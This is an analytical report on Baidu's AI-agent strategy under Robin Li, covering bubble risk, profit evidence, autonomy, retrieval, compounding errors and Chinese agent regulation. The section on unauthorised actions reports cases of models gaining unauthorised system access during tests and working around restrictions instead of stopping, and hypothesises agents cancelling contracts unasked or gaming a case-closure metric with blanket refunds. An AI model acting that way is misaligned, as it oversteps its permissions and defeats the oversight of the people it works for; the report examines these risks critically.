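On 17 November 2026, five days after announcing the internal figures, Li warned of a bubble at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen and set a more demanding standard, that most companies using AI had to achieve profit growth. Caixin reported his view that applications were spreading more slowly than expected while models improved quickly, companies invested heavily in infrastructure, and token use rose sharply. Daily active agents could rise throughout such a bubble if companies ran more agents that did not pay for themselves.

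A 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited in the sponsored Caixin article, is the closest thing to a test of Li's standard. About 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit. About a fifth said their company had limited its use of AI because of running costs, especially the cost of tokens. Li's condition for a bubble, taken literally, is nearly met, but it would be premature to conclude that AI is a bubble.

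 The respondents were giving their own estimates, and a company that is still paying to reorganise its work may see the profit later.

The survey also covers every kind of AI in every region, so it is only indirect evidence about agents in Chinese companies. The same article cites more relevant figures from Deloitte, dated August 2026. Only 15% of the organisations Deloitte surveyed had several agents working together across departments at scale. The article's most rigorous evidence of a benefit is a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* of 5,172 customer-service workers, who resolved 15% more problems per hour with an AI assistant. The less experienced workers improved by about 30%. But that assistant helped people do their jobs, which makes it a copilot in Li's terms.

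For Chinese companies, most of the evidence comes from Baidu's own customers, such as the port, the laser-cutting firm and the hotels. Lenovo's chief executive, Yang Yuanqing, gave a more guarded account in a conversation with Li at Baidu World. He said Lenovo uses AI to forecast demand, schedule production and check quality, but that a forecast is only a draft and people make the final decision. Whether the forecast improves the business depends on purchasing, production and supply-chain staff acting on it together. Yang also has a tie to Baidu, whose February 2026 filing lists him as an independent director.

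Baidu's accounts do not yet show that its 37,000 agents have raised profits. Baidu earned 1.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, after losing 11.2 billion a year earlier, but the earlier loss included a 16.2 billion yuan write-down of assets. Total revenue fell by 1%. Agents may have saved Baidu money while the decline in advertising offset the savings, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

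## How much autonomy agents should have, and what makes them reliable

Agents save a company little if employees have to check everything the agents produce. The economic gains Li hopes for therefore depend on how much work agents can safely do without supervision.

### From copilot to AI worker

In a talk to staff that Wallstreetcn published in September 2024, Li said large models must pass through the stages of copilot, agent and AI worker, with less human review at each stage. A person reviews everything a copilot produces, an agent does some of the reviewing itself, and an AI worker would do mental and physical work independently.

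Sun translates Li as saying that models "inevitably" go through these stages. Li did not explain why every kind of work should go through them, and some kinds probably won't. Software that sorts holiday photographs can work alone from the start because its mistakes do little harm. An AI that advises a judge may remain a copilot however good it becomes, because defendants want a person to be responsible for the verdict.

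Li did not tell staff how autonomous AI should become or who would answer for an AI worker's mistakes. With a copilot, the person who approved the work is an obvious candidate, but nobody approves the work once the AI works alone.

Li does care about responsibility in other settings. According to Xinhua, he complained in November 2026 that resellers of model tokens take no responsibility for the quality of the models or the stability of the service. Xinhua's report on the same event describes Famou, Baidu's agent for industrial planning, as "responsible" for the final business results of a task. This can only mean that Famou works towards those results, because if a bad plan loses a factory a week's production, either the factory or Baidu has to bear the loss.

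### The principle that AI should not replace people

Li came closest to stating a limit on autonomy in his March 2025 article. He wrote that the most basic ethical principle of AI is that its value lies in teaching people and helping them grow, not in surpassing or replacing them.

The rest of the article is hard to reconcile with this principle. Li predicted AI of superhuman intelligence and said everyone might have an AI lawyer, doctor and teacher. He suggested that a digital presenter could sell a Guizhou farmer's fruit better than a real person. He also asked for more driverless cars, which replace drivers even if their makers don't intend that. He said AI creates new jobs, such as prompt engineer and data labeller, and cited a Peking University report that vacancies for driving-system engineers had grown 49% in a year. The principle makes more sense as a hope for society as a whole than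 as a rule about which products to build.

In 2026, Li put more weight on agents' independence. TechNode reported that at Create in May, he said agents would learn from their surroundings, verify their own results and improve how they work. Once they could do all of this in a closed loop, he said, they would rely much less on human intervention.

Li also appears to have urged companies to delegate more authority, but this advice may not be about AI. It comes from Roadshowing's *万物一体 Agents at Scale百度AI开发者大会*, a summary of the event that was apparently generated automatically, since it renders Famou as "Punish-Cat" at one point. The summary places the advice beside calls for fewer layers of management and more talented staff, so Li was probably telling managers to trust their employees. His remark about closed loops is much better evidence that he wants people to intervene less in agents'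 work.

In November 2026 Li said that jobs would not disappear but would converge on two types, "builders", who create new things, and "sellers", who communicate with people and win their trust. Baidu already sells agents for both. Xinhua reported that DuMate, the company's general-purpose agent, generates 90% of its own team's code, and according to the Roadshowing summary, digital humans can earn people's trust and provide emotional value. Li may still be right that people will keep these jobs, since customers may prefer a human seller even when a digital one is available. But the claim that two kinds of job will survive is much weaker than the principle that AI should not replace people.

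### Retrieval and hallucination

Li's main remedy for false statements is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose an employee asks how much leave she gets after five years at a company. A model on its own may give a figure typical of other companies. With RAG, the software first searches the company's handbook, adds the relevant passage to the question, and tells the model to answer from it. The employee can also read the passage herself.

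RAG makes the model much less likely to invent an answer when the right document exists and the search finds it. But the search may return last year's handbook, or the model may overlook an exception for part-time staff. If the handbook does not cover the question, the model may still guess.

Image generation requires a different version of the method. An image generator asked for a particular car outside a particular temple may produce a convincing car that no company makes. Baidu's iRAG addresses this by grounding the new image in existing ones. As Wang Haifeng explained in KrASIA's report on Baidu World 2024, the model identifies what the request requires and retrieves relevant visual elements. It then uses "local attention", which concentrates on parts of the image, to preserve key features such as the shape of the car's headlights, and "global attention", which covers the whole image,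 to keep it clear and sharp.

At that event, Li said few people used models that handle images and other media because their hallucination problem "remains unresolved". Four months later he wrote that RAG had "basically eliminated" large models' hallucinations, and gave this as the reason AI could spread so widely. He did not restrict the claim to text. Baidu could have improved iRAG a lot in that time, but Li offered no evidence of a change that large.

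He also didn't give an error rate. He has a reason to distrust public tests: he told staff in 2024 that developers tune their models to the questions, and that he did not let his own engineers compete for rankings. Baidu could avoid this problem by having people check a random sample of its answers to real users against reliable sources, then publishing the share that were false. Without such a figure, "basically eliminated" could mean one false answer in fifty or one in ten thousand. Li's argument supports the claim that retrieval made models useful for many more purposes, but not that it almost ended hallucination.

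### Reasoning, workflows and checking

Retrieval gives an agent better information, but the agent still has to decide what to do with it. In October 2024, Li acknowledged that reflection, tool use and cooperation between agents were at a very early stage. By March 2025, he expected reasoning models to make agents practical.

A reasoning model works through a problem in steps, which makes it better at planning and at catching contradictions. If it is scheduling a meeting within working hours in three cities, for example, it can convert the times, find that its first choice falls at midnight in one city, and try another time. But if it starts from a wrong fact, such as an outdated time zone, it can reason correctly and still reach a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation.

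Explicit workflows make an agent more reliable by giving it fewer choices. A shop could let a model read a customer's complaint and identify the order, then use ordinary software to check the purchase date, calculate the refund and send any refund above 200 yuan to a manager. The model cannot skip or override this rule because it does not control that step. But the workflow will handle an unusual complaint badly unless somebody foresaw it. In his 2026 advice to companies, Li said their greatest challenge was to connect data, workflows and systems so that AI could operate in a loop that people can verify.

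Reflection means the agent checks its result and tries again if something is wrong. Qingshan (2024), in *文心一言用户规模达4.3亿 百度吴甜分享文心大模型最新进展*, describes a demonstration by Wu Tian, a Baidu vice-president, in which a coding agent was asked for a system to run marketing campaigns. The agent interpreted the request, designed the system, planned the tasks, wrote the code and tried to put it online. If that failed, it used the error message to revise its work and tried again until the system ran.

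This is a strong form of reflection because the error message comes from outside the model. An agent that only rereads its own essay may miss the same mistake again. But running without errors is a low standard for software. A campaign system could meet it and still send every customer the wrong discount.

Wu also said that Baidu's agents can work under a central coordinator, without one, or in a production line. Any of these arrangements can include a separate checker, like the quality-control agent in Miaoda, Baidu's tool for building applications. A separate checker helps because it can start from the customer's request, without the first agent's justifications for its choices. But if both agents use the same model, they may miss the same errors, so a checker is more useful if it runs tests or consults a different source.

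### Why small errors matter in long tasks

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right may be nearly useless for a long task, even though a chatbot that answers 95% of questions correctly may be quite useful, because each step is another chance for the task to fail. If the steps are independent and all of them must succeed, the probability of finishing correctly is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps. For 20 steps at 95%, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

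| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The missing error rate matters because agents work in many steps. Users would barely notice the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy in a conversation, but over 100 steps, an agent with 99% accuracy per step usually fails, while one with 99.9% usually succeeds.

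The way errors compound over many steps is also the best argument for Li's closed loop. Suppose a checker reviews every step and fixes four out of five errors. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, so the chance of completing 20 steps correctly rises from 36% to 82% without a better model.

The checker must also leave correct work alone, because spoiling it can undo much of the benefit of checking. If the checker spoils one correct step in every hundred, success per step is about 98%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps drops to 67%.

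The calculation is a poor way to predict how often a particular agent will succeed, because in real tasks some mistakes do no harm, and an agent may discover an early error later and go back. Errors can also cluster, as when an agent misunderstands the request and then correctly completes every step of the wrong task. But the calculation does explain why an impressive demonstration of a short task is weak evidence about a long one.

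### Actions that nobody authorised

Agents can also get their facts right and still do something they had no permission to do. In the earlier example, an employee asks an agent to list the supplier contracts renewing before June. If the agent reads 1 July as 1 January, it has made a factual error, which better retrieval or a second reading might catch. But it could also read every date correctly and then cancel the expensive contracts, which the employee didn't ask it to do and which may lose the company a supplier.

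Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published examples of the second problem. In July 2026 it disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers a wider range of cases, in which models that met a restriction mostly worked around it instead of stopping.

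These cases show that greater ability will not remove the problem, because finding a way around a restriction takes skill. The cases are not evidence of how often Baidu's agents get around restrictions. Baidu promotes related abilities as strengths. The Roadshowing summary describes agents that call tools by themselves, build new ones, and stay on course through tasks that last hours or days. Such persistence is useful for getting past a broken link, but dangerous when the agent has been denied access.

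Li's preferred measure of success, daily active agents, could make this worse, because an agent can complete its task by finding a way around a refusal but not by stopping to ask for permission. A company that wants agents to stop at the right moment should count a justified stop as a success.

It should also put the most important limits outside the model. An agent without the password to the payment system can't make a mistaken payment through it, and a spending limit at the bank still works if the agent misunderstands its instructions. The Anthropic cases are a reason to test such barriers thoroughly, since a capable agent may find a gap that someone overlooked.

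### How much to delegate

One argument for delegating faster is that checking agents' work takes a lot of people's time. Baidu's internal agents complete more than a million tasks a week. Spending one minute checking each task would take over 16,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of more than 400 people. Requiring approval also causes delays, since work that an agent finishes in seconds may wait over a weekend for a manager to approve it.

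Human approval can also be less reliable than it sounds. Someone who approves 500 nearly identical requests a day is unlikely to read them all carefully. An automatic test applies the same standard to every request, and Li's formula for improvement, "measurable" plus "looping", depends on having such a test. At Qingdao Port, according to the Roadshowing summary, Famou put its plans for placing containers through 248 rounds of improvement, which no manager would want to approve one by one. It used real-world constraints to rule out unsuitable plans.

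The port is a good candidate for a closed loop because a computer can compare plans before anyone moves a container. Many tasks lack this advantage. For example, there is no agreed way to score an apology to an angry customer, and the company can't take it back after sending it. Even when a score exists, an agent may find a bad way to raise it. If a company judges its complaints agent by how many cases it closes, the agent could score very well by offering everyone a full refund.

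The strongest reason to keep human approval is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A checker can correct a wrong figure in a draft, but if it finds a wrong payment after the money has gone, it can only report the error. Approval also lets someone with authority refuse a plan that is accurate and efficient but unacceptable, such as closing the accounts of all elderly customers because they call the helpline too often.

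Baidu's own demonstrations often leave the final decision to a person. In one travel example, an assistant checks the user's calendar and picks flights and a hotel, but waits for the user to confirm them before completing the itinerary. In another, DuMate reads customers' complaints, writes replies and *proposes* compensation. The summary also describes Famou as helping the port's experts make decisions. These arrangements are more cautious than Li's talk of reducing human intervention would suggest, and they are sensible. A company can let an agent search, draft and test freely and still have it ask a person before spending money, deleting records or making a promise to a customer.

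### Chinese rules on agents

Chinese regulators took a similar approach. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other government bodies issued guidelines on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. They call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. Even when the agent decides alone, users keep the right to know what it is doing and the final say over it.

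Li's three stages classify a whole system as a copilot, an agent or an AI worker, and he expects it to advance from one to the next as the technology improves. The regulators instead set autonomy separately for each type of decision. Under their approach, one shopping agent could compare prices freely, need authorisation to place an order, and have no power to take out a loan, and improving its model would not automatically give it the right to borrow.

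The regulators were concerned about unauthorised action as well as factual error. An official warned in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents' autonomy and high level of permissions created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The guidelines call for built-in rules to constrain agents, records to trace their actions, and tools to block them and recover from the damage. In sensitive sectors, the authorities will decide where companies may use agents and can require registration, testing and recalls. Office and entertainment agents face lighter regulation, mainly self-assessment and industry rules.

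The guidelines leave much of the liability question open. They call for platforms and service providers to define each side's rights and responsibilities in their rules and user agreements. A large bank can negotiate such an agreement with Baidu, but a shopkeeper will probably have to accept the platform's terms.

The Chinese government is still promoting agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists 19 areas where the authorities want them used, and the government aims for more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated. Those experts argue that people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it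 down. Their argument holds as long as someone has actually set the limits, which Anthropic's testers mistakenly thought they had done.

More detailed rules are following. In October 2025, the China Software Industry Association issued a standard on the security of agents' actions, though it is a trade association's standard and not a government rule. Xinhua reported that on 6 November 2026 the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. The notice covers agents' permissions and how they carry out tasks, and it requires risk assessments. App developers are to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps, so the user's consent alone may not be enough. Later that month, People's Daily Online reported that Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 17 other organisations had launched a voluntary code on agents.

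The device rules matter to Baidu because, according to the Roadshowing summary, the world's ten largest phone makers all use its cloud services for agents. Li gave his Create speech five days after the May guidelines came out, but TechNode's report of the speech does not mention them. At the event, Baidu's cloud division used language close to the regulators' own when it addressed companies' demand for "secure, controllable" agents. As summarised, its answer was mostly about speed, cost and computing power, and included little about what an agent may do without asking.
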